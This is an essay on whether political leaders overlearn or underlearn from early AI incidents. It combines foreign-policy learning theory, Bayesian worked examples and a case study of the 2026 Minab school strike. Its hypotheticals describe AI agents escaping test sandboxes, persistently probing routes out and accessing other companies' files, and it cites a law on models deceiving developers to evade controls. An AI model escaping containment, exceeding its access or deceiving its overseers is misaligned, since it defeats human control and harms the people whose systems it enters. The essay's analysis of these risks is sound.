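# Will Political Leaders Overlearn or Underlearn from Early AI Incidents?

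## What it means to learn too much or too little from an incident

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm in public view, the officials responsible for the technology draw conclusions about how dangerous such systems are and what to do about them. They *overlearn* if they change a belief or policy more, or apply it more widely, than the incident justifies, and *underlearn* if they change it too little or apply it too narrowly. Political scientists have studied this problem since the 1960s in foreign policy, where leaders also have to act on a few dramatic cases that never repeat exactly, and many of the useful ideas come from that work.

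Because both definitions use the word "justifies", judging whether a leader has overlearned requires comparing the leader's conclusion with the one the evidence supports. The strength of the reaction is not enough to go on, since a sweeping law that a parliament passes in a panic may happen to be about right, and a calm response may be badly complacent.

### Incidents, near misses and warning shots

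An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or which people widely blamed on an AI system. The definition deliberately includes events in which AI played no part. If newspapers blame a trading algorithm for a market crash that began with a broker's typing error, legislators may still hold hearings on trading algorithms and form firm views about them.

A *near miss* is an event that could well have ended in disaster but didn't, by luck. A *warning shot* is an incident that does limited harm and reveals a greater danger to come. One event can be both, but calling it a warning shot is a forecast, while calling it a near miss is a claim about the past. Two advisers who agree on every fact of an incident can therefore still disagree about whether it was a warning shot, because they expect different things from the next generation of systems.

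Two terms from psychology help to explain why some incidents get so much weight. *Vividness* is how concrete, emotional and close to the observer a piece of information is. The *availability heuristic*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in the 1970s, is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Suppose a friend tells you about a fire that started in her tumble dryer and shows you photographs of the blackened wall. Her story is more vivid than the fire service's annual count of dryer fires. If you then give a high estimate of how often dryers catch fire because her story comes easily to mind, you are using the availability heuristic. The correct figure is the *base rate*, which is the share of all dryers in use that catch fire. Vividness and availability often occur together, but they are distinct, since a dull fact that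 you hear every morning also comes easily to mind. Experiments on the effects of vividness have had mixed results.

### Jervis on how leaders learn from history

The American political scientist Robert Jervis developed the best-known account of how decision-makers learn from events. Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* credits him with shaping a wider range of subjects than any other scholar of international relations. Jervis set out the core of the account in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) and expanded it in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*.

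He argues that people fit new information into what they already believe, and that the more ambiguous the information, the more their beliefs shape what they see in it. He cites an experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards with the colours of the suits reversed. The subjects took longer to recognise these cards than normal ones, and sometimes mistook a red spade for an ordinary card. Once they had identified one odd card, they spotted others much faster. A leader's *prior belief*, meaning what he or she thought about a risk and the right policy before an incident, works in a similar way.

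Jervis thinks this can be reasonable, because a view that rests on a large body of evidence should not collapse at the first observation that contradicts it. A scientist who revised the theory after every odd reading would get nowhere. But he also thinks leaders more often hold on to a view too long than give it up too soon, which makes underlearning the more common mistake. He hypothesizes that people fit contradictory information into their existing views more easily when it arrives bit by bit, because each piece is small enough to explain away. If he is right, ten minor AI mishaps spread over two years will change a minister's views less than the same ten in a single week.

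These expectations come partly from past events, some of which influence people far more than others. The 1976 book's chapter on history, quoted in Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, names four variables that affect how much. An event has more influence if the person experienced it first-hand, if it came early in his adult life or career, and if it had important consequences for him or his nation. It has less influence if he knows a wide range of other events, because he can then interpret a new situation in other ways and is less likely to force it to fit an old one. Political scientists have since tested parts of this on the careers of actual leaders.

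*First-hand experience* means having lived through an event or been its target, rather than having read or been briefed about it. It influences which lesson a person takes from the event and how strongly it affects them because, Jervis argues, people remember an event from the position they held in it. An official who spent the week of an AI incident answering journalists will remember a failure of communication, while a colleague who spent that week restoring the servers will remember the incident differently.

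The account's most useful claim for anyone studying incidents is that people remember what happened much better than why. An outcome is usually a single public fact, but it has several interacting causes, some of which stay hidden for months. Jervis wrote in the book that because people learn outcomes without much attention to causation, their "lessons are superficial and overgeneralized". They also get few chances to find out that a lesson is wrong. Our eyes improve because they get constant, unambiguous feedback from the physical world, whereas a head of government may face only a few comparable crises in a career. Domsalla also quotes Jervis as saying that after a policy works, people pay little attention to its costs or to the possibility that it succeeded mostly by luck.

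The soldier and scholar David Petraeus, writing in the US Army journal *Parameters*, traced the same fault to how policy-makers choose analogies. He argued that they too often seize the first one that comes to mind and look no further, and he quoted the historian Ernest May's complaint that they do not stop to "analyze the case, test its fitness". The Cove, a professional-development site of the Australian Army, published a review of Jervis's book that draws from the chapter the advice to pay less attention to what happened and more to why.

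*History, Learning, and International Relations*, an E-International Relations essay on why some historical lessons catch on, points out that these biases are far from universal. Leaders sometimes do search carefully, and cognitive psychology does not explain when they will.

### The lessons of Munich

In September 1938, at a conference in Munich, Britain and France agreed to let Germany annex the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, hoping to avoid war. German troops occupied Prague six months later, and within a year Europe was at war. A generation of politicians concluded that concessions to an aggressor invite more aggression. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, lists leaders who invoked this lesson over the next half-century: Harry Truman when North Korea attacked the South, British prime minister Anthony Eden during the Suez crisis, John F. Kennedy over Soviet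 missiles in Cuba, Lyndon Johnson over Vietnam, and George H. W. Bush over Iraq's seizure of Kuwait.

Such a lesson can depend on a leader's personal history. Eden had resigned from the British government in 1938 over its foreign policy, and events then proved him right. Jervis thinks people who are vindicated against their critics in this way are especially likely to see the original event repeated elsewhere. Eden was therefore probably more inclined than most to see the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, as another Hitler. Nasser's nationalisation of the Suez Canal led Eden to war in 1956.

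Jervis argues that this reasoning was wrong because Hitler's career did not change the probability that another state in another decade was facing an aggressor it had to meet with force. Yet leaders became more alert to that possibility and interpreted ambiguous evidence with it in mind. They often drew the analogy before doing any analysis. When Truman heard that North Korea had invaded the South, he immediately thought of Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931. He could just as well have thought of the nineteenth-century European wars that did not concern the United States.

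This seems mostly right, but it needs a qualification from Jervis's own work. He observes that a person may lack a concept altogether, or may have it but not believe that it describes anything real. One clear case can rightly teach such a person that a certain kind of thing exists, though it is still poor evidence of how common that thing is. The first time an AI system does something that most officials thought impossible, they may have good reason to change their minds sharply about what can happen, but much less reason to change them about how often it will.

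The policy that failed at Munich was based on a lesson from history. *How to Learn Lessons from History* (Garfinkle 2001) gives the usual account, in which European diplomats believed that the First World War had begun by accident and used appeasement to keep nervous governments from stumbling into another. But Nazi Germany was acting deliberately. Jervis reversed George Santayana's maxim to describe this kind of error: "Those who remember the past are condemned to make the opposite mistakes."

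The lesson also lost most of its detail. It presents appeasement and resistance as alternatives, as E-International Relations notes, and ignores the possibility of combining them. It does not specify when it holds. People had mistaken the noticeable features of 1938 for the important ones. The essay proposes that lessons like this have an advantage in politics because simple rules with a single cause do better than complicated ones, and calls to act do better than calls for restraint.

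It is hard to say whether the leaders who used the Munich analogy were wrong. Many people thought so after Vietnam, but Garfinkle remarks that the way the Cold War ended makes the verdict less clear. Results are an unreliable guide, since a leader can make a good decision from a doubtful reading of the past, or a bad one from a sound reading if circumstances have changed. Jervis similarly argues that Winston Churchill's being right about Hitler does not show that he handled evidence better than Neville Chamberlain, because both men fitted each German move into their existing view of Hitler. To judge whether a leader overlearned, one has to ask what the evidence supported at the time.

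### Learning, improvement and policy

In his 1994 review of research on learning in foreign policy, Jack Levy mainly tries to stop people using the word "learning" for several different things. He defines it as a change of belief that results from experience or from observing events. Other scholars require learning to be accurate or effective, so by their definition a leader who draws a false conclusion has not learned. Levy does not require this, because he wants to explain why policies change, and incorrect learning is an important cause. By his definition, Eden learned from Munich, whether or not he drew the right lesson.

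Learning does not have to change policy. Officials may understand what went wrong and keep quiet; Levy cites a study of one American fiasco in which subordinates put themselves at risk if they told the truth. Policy can also change without anyone learning anything, because an election or a reshuffle has brought in people who already held different views. A new AI law in the year after an incident is therefore weak evidence that the incident changed anyone's mind.

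Levy also distinguishes between learning from history and using it. Leaders cite past events to win support for policies that they favour for other reasons, and E-International Relations adds that they sometimes rewrite the history to suit. Suppose a senator has sponsored a licensing bill for two years and declares, the day after an AI incident, that the incident proves the need for licensing. She has gained an argument from the incident but may have learned nothing from it, so an observer should check what she said the year before before calling her response overlearning. Leaders themselves can find it hard to tell whether they are learning from history or using it, since present opinions also affect people's honest reading of the past.

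### Four ways to get a lesson wrong

Suppose an electricity company puts an AI agent in charge of overdue accounts. (An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps and acts on other computer systems by itself.) Customers deal with it through a chat window. One night in January it misreads a column in a payments file and cuts off 4,000 households that owe nothing, and an elderly man dies of cold. Investigators find that the company had let the software disconnect any number of homes without an employee's approval. By then the energy minister has seen the chat transcripts on television and banned chatbots from customer service at every utility in the country.

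Her ban removes chatbots that only explain bills and could never have hurt anyone. It doesn't cover the neighboring water company's billing program, which has no chat window but can shut off a whole town's water without a human check. She has overlearned the incident's surface features and underlearned its cause, so people who call the ban too strong and people who call it too weak are both partly right. A stricter ban on chatbots would not protect the town, because it still wouldn't cover the billing program.

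"Over or under" fits best when the error is in the amount learned. Even if the minister had identified the right cause and the right systems, she might have expected such a failure every winter, or once in a century, when the evidence supported a frequency in between.

An error of *scope* is a mistake about where the lesson applies. Levy notes that a belief about cause and effect may be universal or may hold only for certain kinds of actor, places or periods, so every lesson has a scope, even if nobody states it. The minister could apply her lesson too widely, to all AI, or too narrowly, to only the company that failed. Here she did both, by including harmless systems and missing dangerous ones.

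A *misattributed cause* is either the wrong cause or one of several causes treated as the only one. This error often leads to an error of scope, because the supposed cause determines which other cases look similar. The minister blamed the chat window, which was the wrong cause. If she had blamed only the misread column, she would have identified a real cause but still not addressed the missing human check.

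Near misses make it easy to commit an error of *direction*, which is to draw the opposite lesson from the one the evidence supports. Suppose the same night had been mild. Nobody dies, engineers restore the power by breakfast, and the company reports that its recovery plan worked. The minister concludes that these systems are safer than she had thought. She should conclude that they are less safe, because the software could cut off thousands of homes by mistake, only the weather protected those households, and nothing in the software's design would have stopped it on a colder night. If an adviser now urges her to give the incident more weight without correcting her reading of it, she will only become more confident that the systems are safe.

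## Working out how much an incident should change a leader's mind

Bayes' theorem, a formula from probability theory, gives a way to estimate how much an incident should change a leader's beliefs. The arithmetic is easy, but it requires several numbers, and most of them are hard to find for AI incidents.

### Bayes' rule

Under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence should move a belief according to how much more likely that evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. An event that was equally likely either way should change nothing, however shocking it is. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

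P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the leader's prior belief in the hypothesis, P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(H | E) is how strongly the leader should believe the hypothesis after seeing the evidence.

Suppose a technology minister thinks there is a 20% chance that AI agents regularly escape from the closed-off computers where developers test them and get into other people's systems. Within a year, newspapers report such a break-in, as they did several times in the summer of 2026. She thinks the probability of such a report within a year was 0.9 if agents do this regularly. If they don't, she still puts it at 0.3, because freak accidents happen and reporters sometimes misread them. The top of the formula is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the bottom is 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42. Her belief should therefore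 rise from 20% to 0.18 / 0.42, or about 43%.

Even after an incident that fits the claim perfectly, the claim is still slightly more likely to be false than true, because she started out only 20% sure of it and the incident was only three times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false. She has overlearned if she ends the week 90% sure, and underlearned if she is still 20% sure.

Now suppose that journalists and rival companies are so eager for these stories that a break-in would make the news with probability 0.8 even if break-outs were rare. The calculation becomes 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.64), and her belief should rise only to about 22%. The break-in is as bad as before, but she was very likely to hear of one whether or not break-outs were rare, so hearing of one is weak evidence. The evidence in the formula is "a break-in happened and I heard about it", so an adviser has to estimate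 the appetite for such news as well as how the machines behave.

A year in which no break-in makes the news should also change her belief. With the original numbers, it should fall from 20% to about 3%, and with eager publicity to about 11%. Ministers rarely meet to discuss a year without incidents, so this update is easy to skip, but a leader who revises her belief only after incidents can only raise it.

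If the original figures still held, another break-in the following year would raise her estimate from 43% to 69%. But they may have changed, because the first incident probably led newsrooms to look for more. If that raised the second figure to 0.8, the new break-in should raise her estimate only to 46%.

Leaders who start with different estimates can all follow the rule and still disagree. With the original figures, a colleague who began at 2% should end at about 6%, and one who began at 60% should end at about 82%. Neither has learned too much or too little from the incident. If one of them is wrong, the mistake is in the starting estimate, which the rule can't correct. Leaders can also choose a starting estimate after the event to get the answer they want, which is a good reason to write it down beforehand.

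The right policy also depends on costs, so a modest change in belief can justify a large change in policy. Suppose a separate network for testing agents costs £10 million and would prevent £100 million of damage if the claim is true. It is worth buying at any probability above 10%, so the minister should have bought it before the incident. A £30 million measure that would prevent the same damage is worth buying only above 30%. The incident justifies that measure if she should now put the probability at 43%, but not if she should put it at 22%.

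### Why a rising count can mislead

All the figures above are invented. To replace them with real ones, the minister would first want the base rate of break-outs per test. What she usually gets is a count of reported incidents, which is the product of three quantities:

reported incidents = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

If use of a system doubles and the share of incidents reported rises from one in ten to one in five, the number of reported incidents quadruples even though the system is as safe as before. If the system also becomes twice as safe, the number still doubles. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the same three quantities (use, reporting rate and safety) and warns that without information about deployment, incident reports will probably convince people that AI is becoming more hazardous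 when it is only becoming more common.

Self-driving cars have unusually good records, so Abraham and colleagues could use them to test how closely news coverage tracks reported collisions. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and the miles driven every year. The researchers compared the state's collision reports with the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that editors and volunteers compile mainly from news stories. The two series barely moved together from month to month, with a correlation of 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match. Allowing for a two-month delay in the news raised the correlation to only 0.199, which could easily be chance. When the researchers sorted the months in each series into phases such as "rapid expansion", the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

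Some of that gap is unsurprising, because a collision that only scrapes a bumper must be reported to the state but seldom makes the news. A list of newsworthy crashes could therefore miss most collisions and still track the serious ones. But a minister who judges the trend from the news can't tell whether the coverage is tracking serious crashes.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat, but mileage records show that the number per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, rather than a decline in safety, explains the incidents. Their own test makes this less certain, since a fall of that size could well have occurred by chance (p = 0.274). The cars may or may not have become safer, and the flat count could not settle the question.

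Few other systems record their use the way a car's odometer does. For deepfakes, the same researchers had to use the number of stars that users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, had given to eight popular tools, which measures programmers' interest better than it measures use. For AI agents, the natural denominator is the number of test runs, which usually only the developer can count.

Aviation still has this problem, despite decades more practice. In the United States, pilots can report dangerous moments to a confidential government scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, explains that filing a report about a possible violation protects a pilot from having their licence suspended over it, and that some reports are so short that they seem to have been filed only for that protection. She writes that because filing is voluntary,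 changes in the number of reports do not reliably show whether flying has become more or less safe.

### What AI incident databases can supply

The AIID was modeled on aviation's accident records. Its founder wanted engineers and product managers to be able to look up what could go wrong with a system before they released it (McGregor, 2020, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*). A list of cases serves that purpose well, but it is much less useful to a minister who wants to know how common a failure is.

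The database nearly doubled in seventeen months, from 657 incidents in May 2024 to 962 in March 2025 and about 1,200 in October 2025. The total alone doesn't show how much of that growth came from more harm, more AI or more diligent searching.

News coverage largely determines which incidents enter public databases. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that seven submitter names, one of them "Anonymous", accounted for more than 70% of the AIID's incidents. The most frequent sources were American and British news outlets, with the *Guardian* first. In a second collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, 46.9% of the 905 incidents concerned the United States alone, while only 21 concerned India, which has a far larger population. Merging the two collections would not be easy, since they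 had only six data fields in common.

Coverage of the incidents in the database is just as uneven. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) counted 4,743 reports on the 962 incidents, ranging from one to 58 per incident. McGregor regards the number of reports as a rough measure of interest, since heavily reported incidents tend to be more damaging, more sensational, or both. A forecaster can therefore use it as a clue to which incidents a busy minister is likely to have heard of, though this use has little to do with risk.

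The reports are a poor guide to causes. Journalists rarely have the technical details, and when the AIID began to record formal responses from the companies involved, it obtained one for only 5.8% of new incidents, according to Richards and colleagues.

The collections also define incidents differently, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows. The AIID accepts alleged harm and "near harm". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that runs its own monitor of news reports, requires actual harm. AIAAIC accepts potential harm, but only from events that became public.

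Laws define incidents more narrowly. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident", such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but not near misses. California's SB 53 requires developers to report losing control of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems) if this kills or injures someone. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. New York adopted California's definition after dropping an earlier draft that set the threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage.

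Suppose an agent escapes a test and reads another company's files until an engineer notices and stops it. The AI Incident Database would probably list the event. California might require the developer to report it only if the agent had deceived the developer, and Europe might not require a report at all. Official counts could therefore stay at zero even after several such escapes.

Sidhu and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled whether a failure that keeps recurring is one incident or many. This matters for the minister's calculation because ten break-ins through ten unrelated weaknesses are far better evidence that agents often break out than ten through the same weakness.

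People still want to know how often incidents happen. In early 2026 an informal post on the AIID's blog said that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, the *Guardian* ran a headline saying that a study had found such fraud "taking place on an industrial scale". Abraham and colleagues propose having a panel of people who know an industry interpret the reports. Using the database alone, they could date when Waymo's self-driving cars arrived in California, when its rival Cruise arrived and when Cruise withdrew, each of which changed the amount of driving. The method is sensible, but this was an easy test of it, because anyone who knows the industry already knows those dates.

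### Whether the next systems resemble the last

Even a perfect base rate describes existing systems, and a minister mostly needs to know about future ones. Suppose that agents try to break out in one test run in 1,000, and that last year's agents succeeded in 1% of their attempts. That makes one break-out per 100,000 runs. If this year's agents try just as often but succeed half the time, the rate is one in 2,000, fifty times higher. Nobody could have seen this coming from last year's record unless someone had counted the failed attempts. The old rate can also overstate the risk, if developers have since closed the security gap that the old agents used.

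An adviser therefore has to decide which past cases are similar enough to count, and how much weight to give each. In *Learning What is Similar*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) model people who estimate the probability of an event from past cases, giving more weight to the more similar ones. The estimate is the total weight of the cases where the event happened, divided by the total weight of all the cases. People in the model also learn from experience which similarities matter, so a single precedent can change their beliefs by more than it would if it only counted as one more case.

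Suppose an official looks at ten earlier AI products. Eight were chatbots that never broke out, and two were agents, one of which did. If he weights all ten equally, he estimates a one in ten chance that the next agent will break out. After the break-out, he may decide that what matters is whether a system can act on other computers, and give each chatbot a tenth of an agent's weight. The total weight is then 2.8, so his estimate from the same ten cases rises to 1 / 2.8, or about 36%. This is a reasonable way to learn a lot from one event, provided that he has picked the right feature. The energy minister who banned chatbots reweighted cases in the same way, but by the wrong feature.

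A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If 1,000 similar, independent test runs have passed without a break-out, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). At 100,000 runs a year, that rate would produce about 300 break-outs.

There is a mathematical limit on estimating the risk of kinds of accident that have never happened. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) examines the probability that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has yet seen. It proves that no method can reliably estimate this probability to within a given percentage of its true size without some assumption about how the probabilities are distributed. The proof supposes that every observation comes from the same unchanging source, which is an easier case than AI, where the systems keep changing. Any estimate of the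 probability of a first catastrophe, including an estimate of zero, must therefore rest on assumptions about how the systems work. A minister is right to call such estimates speculative, and an adviser should state the assumptions behind them.

### Learning from one case, or none

Without a method, people may consult very few cases. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* explains the results of experiments on repeated choices by supposing that people consider the most similar occasions they remember, sometimes fewer than five, and so give rare losses too little weight. If a disaster happens on one occasion in twenty, five remembered occasions will include no disaster 77% of the time.

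The classic work on learning better from rare events is *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991), which examines how organisations interpret events that happen once or never. It describes how organisations can learn more by experiencing a rare event more richly and by simulating experience they did not have.

The first is to get more evidence from the same event. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1 rev2* (2022), which applies the idea to airlines, recommends treating unusual events as "detailed stories rather than single data points". After the headline, the minister put the chance that agents often break out at 43%. Suppose investigators then find that the agent tried forty routes before one worked, and that such persistence is four times as likely if break-outs are common as if they are rare. Her estimate should rise to 75%, a bigger change than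 the headline caused. If they find instead that an engineer had pasted a password into the agent's instructions, and this is only a third as likely if break-outs are common, her estimate should fall back to 20%.

Working out how much an incident should change a leader's mind depends on somebody having investigated it. Richards and colleagues mention that Macrae (2022) identified 24 separate sources of risk in the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae could do this because public agencies had published their findings, but no such findings exist for most incidents in the AI Incident Database.

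The second strategy uses *near-histories*, which are events that almost happened, and wholly hypothetical histories. Near-histories can provide a base rate even when no harm occurred. For example, Georgetown University describes an analysis of one month of surveillance data from four American airports, during which no two aircraft collided on a taxiway. At John F. Kennedy airport in New York, however, aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision in eight of 148,883 encounters, or about one in 18,600.

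A forecaster who wants to predict collisions from near collisions has to know how many near collisions occur for each real one. Eight near collisions a month is 96 a year. If one in 1,000 ends in a crash, Kennedy should expect a taxiway collision about once a decade, and if one in 100 does, about once a year. The forecaster can't tell which rate is right from the near collisions alone, so estimating it still requires the judgment that the method was meant to replace.

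Some industries have institutions that study near-histories. *Flirting with Disaster*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission screens the event reports that power plants must file, works out how serious each event was and shares the results with all the plants. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI.

March and colleagues write that these methods are not guaranteed to produce agreement, valid knowledge or better performance. Twenty interviews about one night give a richer picture of what happened, but they don't show how often it happens. Hypothetical histories carry a further risk because people use their existing beliefs to imagine them. If Jervis is right about how leaders fit new information into old views, an official who thinks AI is harmless will imagine an ending in which the safeguards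 held, and count it as experience. Real near misses are also ambiguous, and experiments have tested how people tend to interpret them.

March and colleagues also saw a tension between reaching a shared interpretation and reaching a correct one. A cabinet has to agree on an account of an incident before it can act, but the account it agrees on can be wrong.

A correct lesson can also fail to reach the people who make decisions. Analysts at the Aviation Safety Reporting System noticed from incidents without injuries that skilled pilots had nearly lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even when they kept the prescribed distance. Tamuz reports that the analysts' data never reached the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, and that the agency took no corrective action until after several accidents.

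## Establishing the cause before the first explanation takes hold

A leader can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still learn the wrong lesson if she is mistaken about what caused the incident. The first explanation usually comes from people who know the outcome and little else, and people can go on believing it for months after better evidence appears. After an American missile struck a school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, the first explanation was that an AI system had picked the wrong target. That explanation was probably wrong as stated, though it may turn out to be partly right.

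### The strike on Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of a joint American and Israeli bombing campaign against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, a top target of the campaign. But The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated the two by 2016, and that the school had its own entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt.

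Sources disagree about the number of dead. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, collected Iranian reports that put the toll at 40 on the day of the strike and at 149 pupils the next day. Iranian state media later gave 168, and Iranian officials told reporters that at least 175 people had died. According to Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, state media counted 168 children and 14 adults. In April the county prosecutor lowered the official total from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the upper limit at 168.

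Many people immediately suspected AI, and they had reasons to. American forces were planning strikes with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that incorporates Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic and the Pentagon had just quarrelled publicly because the company refused to allow Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. When Futurism asked whether AI had played a role in the bombing, the Pentagon would neither confirm nor deny it. Albergotti (2026) recalls in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that critics were "eager to pin" the deaths on AI.

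On 7 March, President Donald Trump told reporters that Iran had hit the school. Two days earlier, Reuters had reported that an initial military inquiry found American forces were probably responsible.

On 11 March The New York Times reported the inquiry's preliminary findings, citing people briefed on them. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had drawn up the coordinates from out-of-date information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had labelled the building a military target. Investigators had considered whether an AI model was to blame, but officials thought this unlikely and suspected ordinary human error. A week later Albergotti's sources, some of them former military officials, gave a similar account. They thought the base had probably been on a target list that Central Command had compiled over decades.

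Later reports explained how the list had stayed wrong. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, which found that an intelligence analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but flagged them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. In July, three people told CNN that senior commanders had also bypassed warnings that intelligence about Iranian targets was severely out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform.

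The order of events is the best evidence against the simplest AI explanation. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the military had classified the building as a naval facility before 2019, and Claude became part of Maven only in late 2024. So Claude can't have been the source of the wrong label. It could still have passed the label on, or helped move the target through review too quickly for anyone to question it.

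The official inquiry has not publicly settled any of this. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a formal investigation had begun and would take months. Cohen writes that an officer from outside Central Command submitted an initial report in April, according to lawmakers, and that Central Command has kept it since. His sources add that by early July nobody had ordered the last stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage and needed more time because the failures went back years. Trump conceded in July that old intelligence might have led to the strike, but also suggested pictures of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated". The Pentagon had still not released its findings on 26 November, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed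 the war in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

### What the incident databases recorded

The OECD's incident monitor uses software to summarise and classify news stories, and its entries on Minab contradict both the reporting and each other. The machine-written summary of *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* states that a military AI system, "reportedly Claude, caused a fatal targeting error". The same entry classes the event as a hazard, on the ground that no harm has happened yet. The mistake can be traced to one of the articles in the entry, which is about Anthropic's legal dispute with the Pentagon. The explanation for that article's label matches the explanation for the entry's label word for word.

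The OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), an April entry in its monitor, classes the strike as an incident to which Maven "directly contributed". No public finding supports that causal claim. The OECD notes that the monitor's text does not represent its official views, but a summary can easily reach a minister's briefing without that disclaimer.

Human editors did better in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492*, which has "purportedly" and "reportedly" in its title and mentions the outdated target data. Yet an automatic classification further down the page lists AI as the main cause. One of the entry's two news reports has a headline beginning "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing".

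Minab still counts as an AI incident because many people blamed AI for it. But if someone used these entries to estimate how often AI systems choose the wrong target, Minab would count as a confirmed case, even though the best available reporting suggests a different cause.

### What Congress asked while the cause was in doubt

Albergotti reports that more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in the second week of March. They asked how much the strikes in Iran relied on AI and whether the Pentagon planned to investigate the attack on the school as a war crime.

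*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that by July more than two dozen Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, had sent a letter giving the administration a week to disclose the findings. They also wanted the military to finish the investigation, brief Congress, publish an unclassified version and list specific corrective actions. The Pentagon answered that the investigation was continuing. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, also said that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report.

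In July the senators asked what went wrong and what would stop it happening again. Those were better questions to ask while the cause was unknown, because an honest answer has to deal with the Pentagon's database whatever part AI played. If a lawmaker asks only whether AI chose the school, the Pentagon can truthfully answer no and leave the database as it is.

The Pentagon made a long-term decision about AI before anyone had published a finding. In March it made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

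### The case that AI still mattered

AI may have contributed to the strike without making a mistake, by raising the number of targets and reducing the time people had to check them. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and according to Klare, American forces hit more than 13,000 in 38 days. Albergotti says Maven reduces planning from hours or days to minutes.

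Suppose that one in every 500 entries on an old target list is really a school or a clinic, and that reviewers catch half of these errors. A campaign against 100 targets will then hit 0.1 protected buildings on average, and a campaign against 1,000 will hit one. If the larger campaign also moves faster, and reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors as a result, its average rises to 1.8. That is 18 times as many mistakes as in the smaller campaign, even though the software copied the list correctly every time.

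Some of the reporting supports this. Three people familiar with American target vetting told the *Washington Post* that the speed and scale of the operation may have prevented a fresh review of older targets. The article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, also quotes a source who thought the volume of data could have overwhelmed the staff responsible for updates. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI which simply copies current military tasks "can speed up that type of error". Klare goes further, citing a preliminary assessment by Central Command, and writes that the school had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But he also calls AI's role unclear and human error the most likely cause.

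The weak point in the argument is that a slower campaign might also have struck the naval base in the first few hours, because it was a high-priority target that planners had probably known about for years. Nobody has published how the building got onto the first day's list, how long reviewers spent on it, or how long they would have had without Maven, all of which we would need to know to settle the matter.

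It is also uncertain whether more AI would have prevented the strike. Albergotti suggests it would have, pointing out that an internet search could have found the school. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Finding a school in public business listings is easier than recognising one from above, so Albergotti may be right about the search but too hopeful about the imagery.

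The people who supplied these accounts have their own interests. Blaming human error protects Maven, which the Pentagon was committing to that month. Blaming an old database helps the commanders who bypassed the warnings, because it spreads responsibility over many years and several agencies. One of Cohen's sources said that the Pentagon was "in damage control". In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and its director later lost his job.

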